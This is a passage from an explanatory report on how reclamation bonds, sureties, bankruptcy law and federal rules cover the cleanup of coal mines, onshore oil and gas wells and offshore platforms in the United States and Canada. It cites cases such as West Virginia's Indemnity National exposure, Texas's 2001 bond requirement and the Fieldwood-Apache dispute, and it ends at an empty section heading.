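A surety's bond is better than a self-bond only if the surety can survive its customers' failures. DeSmog's *Exposed* (2020) reports that large insurers were leaving the coal business by 2020 and that a few smaller ones were taking on more liability than they could handle.

West Virginia is the clearest example. The West Virginia Legislative Auditor's *Special Reclamation Funds Report* (2021) found that one surety, Indemnity National, had issued 66.9% of the state's coal bonds, worth about $620m. The state did not limit how much one surety could take on. When the mine operator ERP collapsed, state officials feared that claiming on its bonds, which Indemnity had also issued, would bankrupt Indemnity and eliminate most of the security for the state's other mines. They instead asked a court to appoint a receiver to run ERP's sites, and Indemnity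 provided $1m to start the receivership.

The bonds were also far too small. West Virginia is one of six states with a bond pool, so its operators may post less than the full cost of reclamation. Its bonds have stayed at $1,000 to $5,000 an acre since 2001, and the auditor estimated that they covered 10% of the cost. On that estimate, a company with a $5,000 bond can avoid $50,000 of work by defaulting. It still owes the difference, but it may be judgment-proof. Federal rules require a pool to give operators a "substantial economic incentive" to reclaim, but they don't define the phrase.

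The pool's main income is a tax of 27.9 cents on each ton of coal mined in the state. At 2015 production levels, the tax would raise about $27m a year, so covering the $105m gap between ERP's bonds and its cleanup costs would have taken almost four years of revenue. Production falls when coal companies are failing, so the pool's income shrinks when it has to pay for their cleanup.

The state also reduced the bonds it required from companies that had won awards for good reclamation. Two of these companies later forfeited 41 permits, and reclaiming the land covered by those permits had cost more than $18.6m by 2019.

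In 2022 West Virginia passed a law to create a mutual company that would issue bonds, with $50m from the state. Insurance Journal's *WV Governor Signs Bill Creating Mutual Company for Mine Reclamation Costs* (2022) reported a projection that reclaiming forfeited mines could cost almost $500m over 20 years. A second issuer could reduce the dependence on Indemnity, but an insurer that covers only coal mines has the same correlated risk. Peter Morgan, a Sierra Club lawyer, also told Mountain State Spotlight that the law did nothing for the underfunded pool.

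After Blackjewel filed for bankruptcy in July 2019, what happened to its mines depended heavily on what they were worth. It had bought two Wyoming mines, formerly Alpha's, from Contura, but the permits and bonds were still in Contura's name. Contura had a strong interest in finding a new operator, so it paid one $90m to take over the mines. Blackjewel could not find buyers for many of its Appalachian permits. In 2021 a judge approved a plan that let the company abandon the permits it could not transfer, leaving regulators and sureties to deal with the land.

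### Did the public end up paying?

Defenders of self-bonding can point out that the three big bankruptcies left taxpayers almost none of the self-bonded land to reclaim. Even critics accepted in 2018 that the immediate danger had passed, according to Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine ‘self-bonds’*. Coal companies have also restored a great deal of land. Regulators have released 3.06m acres since 1975, according to the National Mining Association's *U.S. Mining Reclamation* (2025). This is much better than the record before the Act.

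The acreage is weak evidence about self-bonds, however, because it covers land under every kind of security. Wyoming's outcome was good more because the large mines were still worth running and the government controlled their leases than because of the companies' promises. For about 17 months, the public bore a risk of up to $350m on Alpha's Wyoming mines, the amount the priority claim didn't cover. At the rates Boyd reported for the 1990s, a surety would have charged $4m to $12m a year to guarantee the full $411m, whereas Alpha paid nothing for the public's guarantee.

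The defence also counts only land that companies have formally given up. An operator can avoid forfeiting its bond by keeping the permit and delaying the work. More than half of the country's 5,247 coal permits have produced no coal since 2000, according to ABC News' *Hundreds of mines sit abandoned as overseeing agency faces staff shortages* (2026). Many of these sites are partly restored, and about 35% of all permits cover land where reclamation is under way. But GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation*, an October 2026 audit, found hundreds that operators had not reclaimed. OSMRE does not measure how long operators take to reclaim land, and its staff shrank from 408 in 2024 to 265 in May 2026. *Hundreds of nonoperating Appalachian coal mines sit uncleaned* (Ward, 2026) reports that neither federal nor state regulators have forced the companies to act.

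Virginia no longer accepts self-bonds, yet seven companies there hold at least 7,000 acres of idle, unreclaimed mines, according to Virginia Conservation Network (2026). The group campaigns for bonds that cover the full cost of reclamation. West Virginia already requires such bonds from operators that want to leave a mine idle beyond the normal time limit. In December 2020, 61 permits had passed the limit, but only five had the full bond. The auditor estimated that reclaiming the mines under the other 56 permits would cost about $279m.

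## Oil and gas wells on land: small bonds, orphaned wells and bankruptcy

An unplugged oil well does less damage than an open coal mine, but there are far more unplugged wells. When a well stops producing, a crew has to pull out the equipment, pump in cement to seal off the layers that hold oil, gas and groundwater, and restore the site. An unplugged well can leak methane and contaminate drinking water. The United States has about 2.1m abandoned, unplugged wells and nearly 1m that still produce, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026).

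Operators usually have to post a bond for this work, as coal companies do. Coal regulators normally base the bond on the cost of restoring the particular mine, but many well regulators accept one fixed sum for all of an operator's wells.

### What plugging costs and what the bonds cover

Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, but some wells cost far more. Costs in New Mexico have ranged from about $8,000 to more than $1.1m, depending on factors such as depth, age and location, according to *Direct Testimony of Robert Arscott, Ph.D* (Arscott, 2025), given to state regulators on behalf of small producers. The state's own average cost rose from $30,000 in fiscal year 2019 to $163,000 in 2024, perhaps partly because it plugs the most dangerous wells first.

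A blanket bond covers many wells for a fixed sum. The Texas Natural Resources Code's *Blanket Bond* (2026) sets that sum at $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more. An operator with 99 wells therefore posts about $505 a well, or 2.5% of the cost of a cheap plugging job. An operator with 1,000 wells posts $250 a well.

Bonds on federal land have been small too. GAO found in 2019 that they averaged $2,122 a well, while restoring a well site cost about $71,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025). The group also cites an estimate of at least 15,913 known orphaned wells (unplugged wells with no solvent operator) on federal and tribal land at the end of 2021.

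In the 15 states that produce nearly all the country's oil and gas, bonds cover less than 2% of a projected $151.3bn cleanup cost, according to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*. Taxpayers are unlikely to owe the whole difference, because the $151.3bn is what cleanup would cost if the government did all the work. In New Mexico, operators have done about 95% of the plugging. But it may be harder to get operators to plug the remaining wells, since many belong to companies with little money.

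### Texas makes every operator post a bond

Before 2002, a Texas operator with no significant violations in the previous four years could pay a $100 fee instead of posting a bond. Until late 2000, another $100 a year let an operator put off plugging an idle well indefinitely. The Texas House Committee on Environmental Regulation's *Interim Report 2002* describes a few operators who bought large numbers of idle wells, stripped and sold the equipment, then went out of business and left the state to plug the wells.

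In June 2001 the Texas legislature required every operator to post a bond, letter of credit or cash deposit. Operators could choose between the blanket amounts, which have not changed since, and $2 per foot of well depth. Until September 2004 they could instead pay a non-refundable yearly fee of 12.5% of the bond. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in the state, began enforcing the rule in March 2002. Each firm had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, so some had to do so almost a year before others.

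In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used this timetable to study the requirement's effects. The table draws on the paper's online appendix. Its exit rates cover years that run from March to February.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All firms leaving the industry in a year | 9.2% (2001) | 14.9% (2002) |
| Smallest fifth of firms | 16.5% (2001) | 28.3% (2002) |
| Largest fifth of firms | 7.0% (2001) | 7.1% (2002) |
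| Wells orphaned by firms leaving the industry | About 16 a month | About 3 a month |
| Violations of water-protection rules, per lease | – | Down about 23% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases), per active drilling rig | – | Down about 69% |

Some of the firms that left in 2002 would have closed anyway. Boomhower attributes five to seven percentage points of that year's exit rate to the bond requirement. The rate dropped to 5.5% the following year, so the requirement may also have led some firms to close earlier than they otherwise would have.

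The smallest 80% of firms produced about 5% less oil and gas once the requirement applied to them, and many of their better wells went to new operators. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 12.8% of high-quality leases were transferred in the year the requirement took effect, compared with 3.9% in the years around it. Most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The lost output was expensive to produce and may have done more harm than it was worth.

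#### How strong the evidence is

The evidence on exit and production is strong. The Railroad Commission assigns the renewal months, so a firm could not choose a late month to delay posting its bond. Boomhower could compare the output of firms that already had to post bonds with that of similar firms that did not, in the same month and at the same oil price. Renewing a licence had no measurable effect on small firms' output in the three years before the bond requirement was phased in or the three years after.

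The environmental results are less certain because they come from comparing Texas before and after the change. Boomhower compares violations before and after June 2001, when the law passed, although firms did not have to post bonds under it until nine months later. Firms may have improved early because they knew a surety would look at their record. But in November 2000 the Railroad Commission had also begun to require bonds for wells idle more than three years. Boomhower checked only those other Texas rule changes that dated from 2001 and 2002, so the earlier rule could explain part of the improvement.

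Two further comparisons make the bond requirement a more likely cause. The American Economic Association notes that violations fell among small drillers but not among large ones, and a general change in inspections should have affected both. Boomhower also found that, relative to Louisiana, blowouts in Texas fell by 51% and the share of departing firms that left orphaned wells fell by 4.6 percentage points. A national change in the industry is therefore unlikely to explain those two results.

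These small bonds had large effects because even $25,000 was a serious obstacle for many producers. A fifth of Texas producers had revenue of less than about $27,000 a year. A firm had to find the cash or persuade a surety to back it, and the firms with the worst environmental records tended to leave the industry. The requirement seems to have worked more by screening out weak operators than by making the remaining firms set aside enough money.

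Its effect on the state's backlog is harder to judge. Orphaned wells in Texas fell from about 18,000 in 2002 to 9,372 in April 2016, according to TIPRO (2023), an association of Texas producers. The state was also plugging wells with its own cleanup fund during those years, so bonds explain only part of the drop. By April 2026 the number was back above 11,000, and another 159,000 wells were inactive, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans*. Inflation had also eroded the value of the bonds. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reported that they covered only a sixth of the state's cleanup costs in 2015.

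A bond of this size can leave plugging costs uncovered, as the case of CORE Petro shows. The small company, run by a married couple, specialises in nearly exhausted wells and has posted $50,000. According to Insurance Journal, one of its owners said they could not afford to plug all their wells even if they wanted to. A Texas well counts as active if it produces as little as one barrel a month for 12 months, so an operator can postpone plugging for years by pumping very little oil. The company says its wells comply with the rules.

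### Selling old wells to smaller companies

Large companies rarely orphan wells, but they can sell them to companies that might. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracks hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8% of wells changed operator each year, not counting several large mergers, or once every 13 years for an average well. Operators were more likely to sell wells that earned little, usually to smaller companies.

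These sales can be innocent. A small firm with low overheads can make money from a well that a large one would shut, so selling it gets more oil out of the ground. But the buyer may also be judgment-proof, meaning it has too little money to cover its liabilities. Suppose a well will earn another $30,000 and then cost $80,000 to plug. It is worth –$50,000 to a company that will have to pay for the plugging, but $30,000 to one that expects to be bankrupt by then. Both companies gain from a sale at any price in between, at the public's expense.

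Five years after a sale, idle wells that had been sold were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged than idle wells that had not. The gap was wider for small buyers. Compared with wells that large firms kept, wells that a large firm sold to a small one were about nine points less likely to be plugged, and wells that one small firm sold to another were about 13 points less likely.

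After a sale, wells produced about as much as wells that had not been sold. They should have produced more if buyers were simply better at running old wells. Wells sold to small firms were more likely to stay in production, which supports that explanation, but they produced less.

The study cannot rule out that sellers pick wells that would have been slow to get plugged anyway, for instance because they are expensive to plug. An unplugged well is also not necessarily an orphan, since its owner may still plug it. But the pattern is what one would expect if companies sell some wells partly to avoid cleanup costs. A Texas working group of regulators, producers and landowners identified the same problem in 1999. Capital & Main describes wells passing through a string of ever-smaller companies before the last one goes bankrupt. Offshore, regulators can pursue former owners for the cost.

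Hausman told the University of Michigan's Ford School that plugging rules need to cover all wells and all companies. A bond large enough to pay for plugging would remove most of the gain from these sales, because the buyer would have to replace the seller's bond before taking over the well. In the example, a buyer that had to post $80,000 would no longer offer anything for the well.

### Where cleanup ranks in bankruptcy

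When the last owner goes bankrupt, a trustee sells whatever has value and pays the creditors. Plugging an exhausted well brings the creditors nothing, so the trustee has good reason not to spend money on it. American bankruptcy law generally lets trustees abandon property that burdens the estate.

The US Supreme Court limited a bankruptcy trustee's power to abandon property by five votes to four in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986). Quanta Resources, which processed waste oil, had gone bankrupt with toxic chemicals on its sites. Its trustee abandoned one in New York, removing the guards and shutting down the fire-suppression system, and the state had to make the site safe. The Court held that a trustee may not abandon property in breach of a law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards.

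It described this exception as narrow, and many lower courts have applied it only where the danger is imminent. A well leaking into a town's water supply should qualify, but one that has sat idle for ten years without an obvious leak may not, although it could start leaking later.

#### Debts and continuing duties

Bankruptcy can cancel a debt but generally not a duty to obey the law in the future. This distinction is hard to apply to cleanup because most cleanup duties cost money to fulfill. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), Ohio had ordered the operator of a waste site to clean it up, then had a receiver take over the site. By the time the operator filed for bankruptcy, the state wanted only payment, and the Supreme Court treated the order as a debt that bankruptcy could cancel. Courts have been more willing to preserve orders to stop ongoing pollution.

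A state that promptly plugs a struggling company's wells and bills the company may end up as an ordinary creditor if the company then fails. If the state instead keeps ordering the company to plug the wells, it has a stronger legal position, but the wells may leak in the meantime. Even if the duty to plug survives bankruptcy, nobody is left to carry it out once the company has sold its assets and closed.

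In a liquidation, the state's best hope is usually to have the cost of plugging wells treated as an administrative expense. Administrative expenses are the costs of running the bankrupt estate, such as the trustee's fees, and are paid before ordinary unsecured debts. DeSmog's *With Bankruptcies Mounting, Faltering Oil and Gas Firms* describes a case in which an owner had sold its valuable wells and tried to abandon the rest. The court held that Texas and federal law required the trustee to plug the unproductive wells, even if the estate earned nothing from them.

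But even an administrative expense normally ranks behind a bank's claim on its collateral. Oil companies often borrow against their producing wells, so the bank may take most of the estate's value.

#### Canada's *Redwater* decision

In January 2019, Canada's Supreme Court ruled five to two that the estate of Redwater Energy, a small bankrupt Alberta producer, had to meet its cleanup obligations before it paid any creditors, including its lender, ATB Financial. Redwater had 127 wells, pipelines and facilities, many of them exhausted. Its trustee wanted to sell the productive ones for ATB's benefit and disclaim the rest. The court refused to allow this. It reasoned that Alberta's regulator was enforcing a duty owed to the public and was not a creditor collecting a debt.

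The difference can be large. Suppose a bankrupt company owes a bank $10m, secured on its good wells, and its exhausted wells would cost $6m to plug. Leaving aside legal fees, the money available for plugging is:

| Value of the good wells | If the bank comes first | Under *Redwater* | Unpaid under *Redwater* |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12m | $2m | $6m | Nothing |
| $8m | Nothing | $6m | Nothing |
| $1m | Nothing | $1m | $5m |
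| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | $6m |

*Redwater* also affects lending before any company goes bankrupt. A bank that knows it will be paid only after the cleanup has reason to check a borrower's idle wells and to insist that the borrower plug some of them while it still has income. American lenders had a similar incentive before Congress narrowed their Superfund liability in 1996, but a bank in Alberta can lose no more than its loan. Small producers will probably find it harder to borrow as a result of *Redwater*.

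Priority does not help when the bankrupt estate has no assets to distribute, as in the last row of the table. The last owner of an old oilfield is often in this position, because the good wells have run dry or an earlier owner has kept them. A bond avoids this problem because the money comes from outside the estate. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* warns that the shift to renewable energy threatens the whole system of cleanup laws. If demand for oil falls permanently, many producers could fail at once, as coal companies did in 2015 and 2016, and their wells would be worth little.

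### Who pays for the orphans

States pay to plug orphaned wells with industry levies, forfeited bonds and federal grants. New Mexico's fund, which receives part of a tax on oil and gas production, held more than $60m in mid-2024. The state had also received $55.5m in federal grants by 2025 and was eligible for another $111.8m. Forfeited bonds brought in almost nothing, partly because the state had rarely pursued them, according to Arscott. In 2023 Texas used federal money to plug 663 wells at an average of about $33,000 each.

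This spending deals with real hazards, but it gives operators no reason to plug their own wells, like a pooled fund with a flat fee. Some of the newer money also pays to plug wells that still have an owner. A federal programme to cut methane emissions awarded Texas $134m, which the state plans to spend on plugging low-producing wells whose operators volunteer. CORE Petro's co-owner said that with a grant, "we'd be plugging wells all day". If operators come to expect such grants, the careful ones that would have paid for the work themselves have a reason to wait.

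### The federal increase of 2024 and the plan to reverse it

In 1951, the Bureau of Land Management, which oversees oil and gas leases on federal land, set a minimum bond of $25,000 for all of an operator's wells in a state. In 1960, it set a minimum of $10,000 for a single lease. It did not raise either minimum for more than 60 years. Operators could also cover all their federal wells nationwide with one $150,000 bond. Taxpayers for Common Sense points out that the average nationwide bond covered 295 wells, at $671 per well.

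In April 2024 the Bureau raised the minimum bond to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for a state, and abolished nationwide bonds. An operator with 100 wells in one state would have a minimum bond of $5,000 per well, up from $250 but still only 7% of the $71,000 average cost.

Few operators have had to comply yet. The deadline for statewide bonds was June 2026, but the Bureau of Land Management's *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds* moved it to June 2027, which is also the deadline for lease bonds. On 24 June 2026, the Bureau of Land Management (2026) proposed lowering the bonds back to $10,000 and $25,000, and asked whether to bring back nationwide bonds. It argued that the higher amounts tie up capital and that many small operators might be unable to obtain such bonds.

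The public had until 24 August to comment. Groetzinger (2026), in *Commenters overwhelmingly oppose BLM's rollback of oil and gas rule, analysis finds*, reported that 99.5% of 15,822 comments opposed the rollback. The count comes from an advocacy group, and such totals reflect who organised a campaign more than whether a rule is sound. In September, Wyoming ranchers also complained about the lower minimums, according to Bolster (2026), in *Error in a Recent BLM Lease Sale Has Wyoming Residents Concerned*.

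The Bureau accepts that low minimum bonds could weaken the incentive to restore well sites. It responds that it reviews every bond at least every five years and can demand more from risky operators. Under a 2024 policy, it requires a bond for the full cost when more than half of an operator's wells are idle. If the Bureau applied it rigorously, this system would be better than a flat minimum because riskier operators would have to post larger bonds.

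The Bureau's record gives some reason for doubt. It could already raise individual bonds before 2024, yet it reported that year that 70% of statewide bonds were at the minimum, according to the Coalition to Protect America's National Parks (2026). The newer policy is stricter and may do better, but it requires the most money from operators whose wells have already stopped earning, and an operator that cannot find the money may go bankrupt. The Bureau can bar that operator from new leases, but this does little to deter a company that is about to close.

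### The small producers' objection

Small producers say that large bonds would drive them out of business even if they fully intended to plug their wells. Arscott made this argument in August 2025 against a proposed New Mexico rule, which would require operators to post $150,000 for each idle or low-producing well. An operator with more than 15% of its wells in that category would have to post $150,000 for every well.

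Under the rule, one well's decline can sharply raise the bond an operator must post. An operator with nine active wells and one idle well would post $400,000. If one of the active wells became a low producer, the share of idle or low-producing wells would rise from 10% to 20% and the bond to $1.5m, even if the other eight wells produced as much as before. The flat $150,000 per well is also more than many wells cost to plug.

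A small firm may have to post the whole bond amount in cash. M&K Oil, a family company that has drilled in Wyoming since 1974, told Cowboy State Daily that it had tried several times to buy a surety bond and failed (*Wyoming Fights Biden Rule*, 2025). If capital costs a firm 10% a year, a $150,000 deposit costs it $15,000 a year. The cheapest gas wells in New Mexico cost $14,400 to $24,000 a year to run, so the deposit could roughly double the cost of keeping one open. The firm gets its deposit back only after it has paid to plug the well, so it may plug the well early and leave behind oil or gas that was worth extracting.

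Arscott also argues that most operators have far more to lose than their bond. A company that fails to plug its wells risks fines and the loss of its permission to operate. The argument is persuasive for a company with many productive wells, but much less so for one that owns only old wells, since it has little future business to protect.

The Texas results partly support the objection. Many small firms did leave, and Boomhower acknowledges that the cost of bonds can exclude some firms that ought to operate. But larger firms took over most of the production that small firms gave up, and many wells that might have been orphaned were not. The bond requirement mainly hurt the owners of weak firms and had much less effect on the state's oil output.

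However, Texas is a poor guide to the effects of bonds as large as New Mexico's might be. Texas required $25,000 from a firm with ten wells. New Mexico, which was still working on its rules in April 2026, might require $1.5m, 60 times as much. Larger firms bought the good Texas wells because they could add them to a blanket bond at little or no extra cost. A buyer that had to post $150,000 for each additional well might not want them.

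Texas has chosen to regulate idle wells directly. Under Senate Bill 1150, passed in 2025, operators will have to plug any well older than 25 years that has been idle for 15 years or more, with some exemptions, according to Insurance Journal. The rule avoids tying up capital in bonds, but it does not help if the operator cannot pay.

Much of the burden on small firms comes from the timing of the bond. Under New Mexico's proposal, the required bond would be largest when a well is nearly exhausted, and by then a small company often owns it. A state could instead require the full bond when a company drills the well, or collect it from revenue during the first productive years. The original owner would then bear most of the cost and could transfer the bond with the well. This would not help with wells that are already old, since their most profitable owners have often sold them.

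## Offshore platforms: cleanup duties that return to former owners

An oil company that sells an old well in federal waters remains liable for the cost of plugging it, while sellers of wells on land often escape that cost. If the buyer goes bankrupt, the government can order the seller to plug the wells and remove the platform, even decades after the sale. This work, called decommissioning, will cost an estimated $35bn to $41bn across the federal shelf, according to BOEM's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026).

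### What a seller still owes

Every company that holds a share of an offshore lease is jointly and severally liable for decommissioning everything on it. A company that sells its share stays liable for whatever was there when it sold, but not for wells or equipment that later owners add. BSEE, the bureau that enforces decommissioning, can choose which former owner to pursue. A 2020 proposal would have made it start with the most recent one, but the bureau withdrew that provision (BSEE, 2023).

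Suppose a major oil company installs a platform and drills ten wells, which will together cost $50m to decommission. It sells them to a small company, which drills two more wells that will cost $8m to plug and then goes bankrupt. The regulator can order the major oil company to do the $50m of work. No former owner is liable for the two new wells, so the public pays the $8m unless the small company posted security.

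Staying liable discourages a major from selling a platform to a buyer that won't pay for the cleanup. Suppose the platform had only $20m of profit left when the major sold it, and the cleanup would cost $50m. On land, a buyer that expected to be bankrupt before the cleanup could offer up to $20m, and the seller would also avoid the cleanup bill. Offshore, a major that sold for $15m and later had to pay for the cleanup would lose $35m overall, compared with $30m if it kept the platform. A sale still makes sense if the buyer can run the platform better, since a buyer that could earn $60m from it could pay for the cleanup and have $10m left.

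The seller also has a reason to prefer a solvent buyer. If one bidder has a 40% chance of defaulting on the $50m and another has a 10% chance, the seller's expected cost is $20m with the first and $5m with the second, so the first would have to offer at least $15m more. Alternatively, the seller can accept the weaker bidder and demand security, as Apache did.

### Fieldwood and Apache

Fieldwood Energy, which a private equity firm set up in 2012, bought most of its shallow-water properties in the Gulf of Mexico from Apache in 2013. It agreed to decommission them and to repay Apache if the government made Apache do the work instead. Some of Fieldwood's revenue went into a trust for this purpose. Fieldwood also had to provide about $500m of further security, which the US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas itemised in *Zurich American Insurance Company v. Apache Corporation*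 (2024).

| Security in Apache's favour | Amount | Who bears the loss if Fieldwood cannot repay |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank letters of credit, 2015 | $300m | Zurich |
| Deutsche Bank letter of credit, 2016 | $50m | HCC |
| Surety bond, 2018 | $75m | Everest |
| Surety bond, 2018 | $73m | Philadelphia Indemnity |
| Total | $498m | |

Fieldwood went through bankruptcy in 2018 and filed again in August 2020, with nearly $2bn of debt and billions of dollars of decommissioning to do, according to Weil, the law firm that represented it. Under the plan the court approved in June 2021, Fieldwood's lenders took over some of its offshore assets in exchange for about $1bn of the debt it owed them. The former Apache properties went to new companies, including GOM Shelf.

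The four insurers objected to the plan, predicting that the properties would not earn enough to pay for their own cleanup and that Apache would then claim on the security. Other oil companies that might have to pay for Fieldwood's leases also objected. BP estimated its possible costs at $340m and complained that the managers behind the plan had led Fieldwood into bankruptcy twice in three years, according to OE Digital's *Oil Firms Challenge Fieldwood's Reorganization Plan*.

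The insurers settled, giving up any defence they then had against paying. The plan took effect on 27 August 2021, and 12 days later GOM Shelf told the regulators that it was defaulting. BSEE ordered Apache and other former owners to do the work. Apache began it and drew on the trust to pay for it.

In June 2023 the insurers sued Apache in a Texas state court, alleging that it had engineered the default. They also said it had taken tens of millions of dollars from the trust for maintenance and monitoring, which they did not regard as decommissioning. The state court refused to bar Apache from drawing on the letters of credit and surety bonds while the case was pending. The bankruptcy court then declared the lawsuit void because it revived claims the insurers had settled. In September 2024 it held that the insurers owed Apache its legal fees because they had violated the plan.

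Weil, Fieldwood's law firm, says the plan dealt with all of Fieldwood's decommissioning at no cost to taxpayers. The firm has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the government could hold solvent former owners responsible. Apache's security shifted up to $498m of the cost to insurers, but Apache had to fight them in court to keep its access to the money. According to the insurers, the plan meant Apache would have to spend its own money only after the trust and the security ran out.

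### How many sellers protect themselves

Other sellers have taken precautions, as Apache did. BOEM's 2026 document cites evidence that sellers now require their own surety bonds or have buyers pay into a trust account at the time of sale, though it gives no figure for how many do. Other bonds protect both the government and private companies. In 2024 W&T Offshore, a Houston producer, replaced a $5.075m bond for a Gulf lease, and BOEM recorded the government and two other energy companies as parties that could claim on it.

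But sellers do not always ask for security. IPAA (2026), a trade group for independent producers, told BOEM that many majors had preferred a higher price to security. The group has a reason to stress this because its members are often the buyers, but the size of some sellers' exposure supports the claim. Chevron estimates that it could owe about $2bn for owners that default, according to Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on offshore regulation. Liability gives sellers a reason to be careful, but they may still prefer cash now to protection against a default that may be 20 years away.

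### The 2024 rule

BOEM has long required a basic bond for each lease or area. It could also demand more security from companies that looked financially weak, but it often waived this. In 2015 GAO found that bonds and other security covered less than 8% of an estimated $38.2bn of decommissioning costs, mainly because of these waivers.

More than 30 offshore leaseholders have gone bankrupt since 2009, including some that had received waivers. ATP Oil & Gas had a waiver when it filed in 2012, and Energy XXI and Stone Energy received theirs less than a year before filing, according to BOEM's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2024). In most of the bankruptcies since 2009, another company bought the leases or the reorganised company kept them.

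That document set out a stricter rule, which BOEM expected to require $6.9bn of new security, phased in over three years. A leaseholder could avoid posting security only if it or a current co-owner had an investment-grade credit rating, or if the oil and gas left in the lease was worth at least three times the cost of decommissioning. Having a rich former owner did not exempt it. BOEM estimated that the rule would cost the industry $559m to $573m a year, most of it paid by small companies. That annual cost is about 8% of the new security, far more than the 1% to 3% that sureties charged in the 1990s, probably because the rule was aimed at companies with poor credit.

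Several states and industry groups sued in federal court in Louisiana in June 2024. In April 2025, after the change of administration, the court put the case on hold at both sides' request. In March 2026, BOEM proposed a replacement rule and acknowledged that it had not yet demanded the security that the 2024 rule called for.

| | 2024 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest credit rating that exempts a leaseholder | BBB− | BB− |
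| Average share of companies with that rating that default within a year | 0.21% | 0.87% |
| Does a former owner with that rating exempt the leaseholder? | No | Yes, for the work that owner is liable for |
| Likelihood that the required sum covers the full cost | 70% | 50% |
| BOEM's estimate of the effect | $6.9bn more security | $6.2bn less of a burden on industry |

The default rates look low because they cover only one year. If they stayed constant for 20 years, about 4% of the companies rated BBB− would default, compared with 16% of those rated BB−. BOEM argues that one year is the right period because it reviews companies' finances at least annually and can demand security when a rating falls. But a company whose rating has just fallen may struggle to find a surety. Under the proposal, the current leaseholder could also face a sudden demand for security because a former owner's credit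 had deteriorated, even if the leaseholder's own finances had not changed.

Comments closed on 15 May 2026. By the middle of the year the government had given no date for a final rule, and Bud's Offshore Energy thought a new proposal was likely. In July the Interior Department merged the two bureaus that managed offshore energy (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The 2024 rule was still law, but it had produced little of the security it was meant to raise.

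### Do former owners make bonds unnecessary?

The oil industry disagrees about this because majors are often the former owners and independents the current ones. Independents want the government to rely on former owners' liability. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the federal government, says almost all the leases affected by the 2024 rule had a well-capitalised former owner, so new bonds would duplicate existing protection. The Independent Petroleum Association of America (IPAA) adds that majors chose higher sale prices over security, and that the 2024 rule would give them the protection they had declined.

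Majors reply that the proposal would leave them bearing other companies' risks. The American Petroleum Institute (API), whose members include the majors, and a Louisiana trade group say that sellers had relied on rules requiring their buyers to provide any extra security. This is not very convincing, since BOEM waived security so often that a seller could hardly count on it. The complaint is fairer for companies that sold before 1997, because they had less reason to demand their own security from buyers. API says federal rules first made sellers jointly liable that year.

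Taxpayers care more about whether somebody pays for cleanup than about fairness between oil companies. BOEM now argues that where a solvent former owner exists, a bond posted with the government protects that owner and not the public. This is largely right about who pays, but a bond can also affect how well the current owner maintains the platform and when it plugs idle wells. API and LMOGA (2026), which have an interest in the outcome, warn that owners freed from posting security could neglect maintenance and plugging. Their warning fits Shavell's account of judgment-proof firms. A surety can refuse to cover a careless operator, while a company that sold the platform 20 years ago usually has no say in how the new owner runs it.

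Relying on former owners also leaves some cleanup uncovered. They owe nothing for equipment that later owners added, and some leases have no former owner. Under its proposal, BOEM could still demand security in both cases. The agency reports that fewer offshore companies have gone bankrupt since 2019, but that losses have risen recently because of properties with no former owner to pursue.

The public has paid little so far. Opportune (2026), a consultancy that opposes the stricter rules, calls the number and cost of cases in which taxpayers had to pay "miniscule". BOEM argued in 2024 that companies had removed relatively few major facilities, so low past losses were a poor guide to future ones. GAO took a similar view and recommended that year that BOEM require more security. The cleanup backlog supports their view. More than 2,700 wells in the Gulf were overdue for cleanup, according to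 Oil & Gas Journal's *Interior proposes rollback of Biden-era offshore financial assurance rule* (2026), and taxpayers pay nothing for a well while its cleanup is being postponed.

A shared bond, which both the government and the former owner can claim on, would partly answer the objection about duplication because the current owner would not have to buy separate bonds for the same platform. BOEM's 2026 proposal would explicitly accept such bonds. Apache's security, by contrast, was payable only to Apache.

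### W&T and its sureties

Most offshore security consists of surety bonds. A surety can recover little from a bankrupt customer, so it may ask for collateral. Several of W&T Offshore's sureties did so in 2024. One of them, U.S. Fire, had issued about $93.5m of bonds and asked for the same amount in cash, according to W&T's disclosure. The sureties that went to court wanted $183.7m in total, and Philadelphia Indemnity, which had also backed Fieldwood, asked for another $71m.

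Two of the sureties argued in court papers quoted by The Texas Lawbook that the "plain and unambiguous terms" of their contract with W&T allowed them to demand collateral. Offshore (2024) reported that W&T accused its sureties of violating antitrust law by colluding to demand collateral and higher premiums.

U.S. Fire and W&T both had reason to worry. Even at a premium of 8% a year, U.S. Fire would have earned only about $7.5m a year for risking $93.5m. But if W&T had to back the bond entirely with cash, it would tie up as much money as if it had made a deposit with the government, and it would still owe the premium.

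W&T settled with two of its largest sureties, which withdrew their demands and kept its premium rates unchanged until the end of 2026 (*W&T Offshore settles lawsuit with major surety providers*). The other sureties kept pursuing theirs, but in June 2025 a magistrate judge recommended against making W&T hand over about $100m before trial, finding that the sureties had not shown they would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. A federal judge agreed in March 2026, according to Law360's *W&T Offshore, Inc. et al v. Endurance Assurance Corporation et al*.

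That ruling did not settle whether the contracts entitle the sureties to the collateral. If they do, a surety can demand cash from an operator just as the operator's finances weaken, which could push it into the bankruptcy that the bond was meant to cover. If they do not, sureties will have to rely more on premiums and on choosing customers carefully, and weaker operators may find bonds more expensive or impossible to buy.

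## Putting a figure on harm: damage to nature and bonds for worst cases

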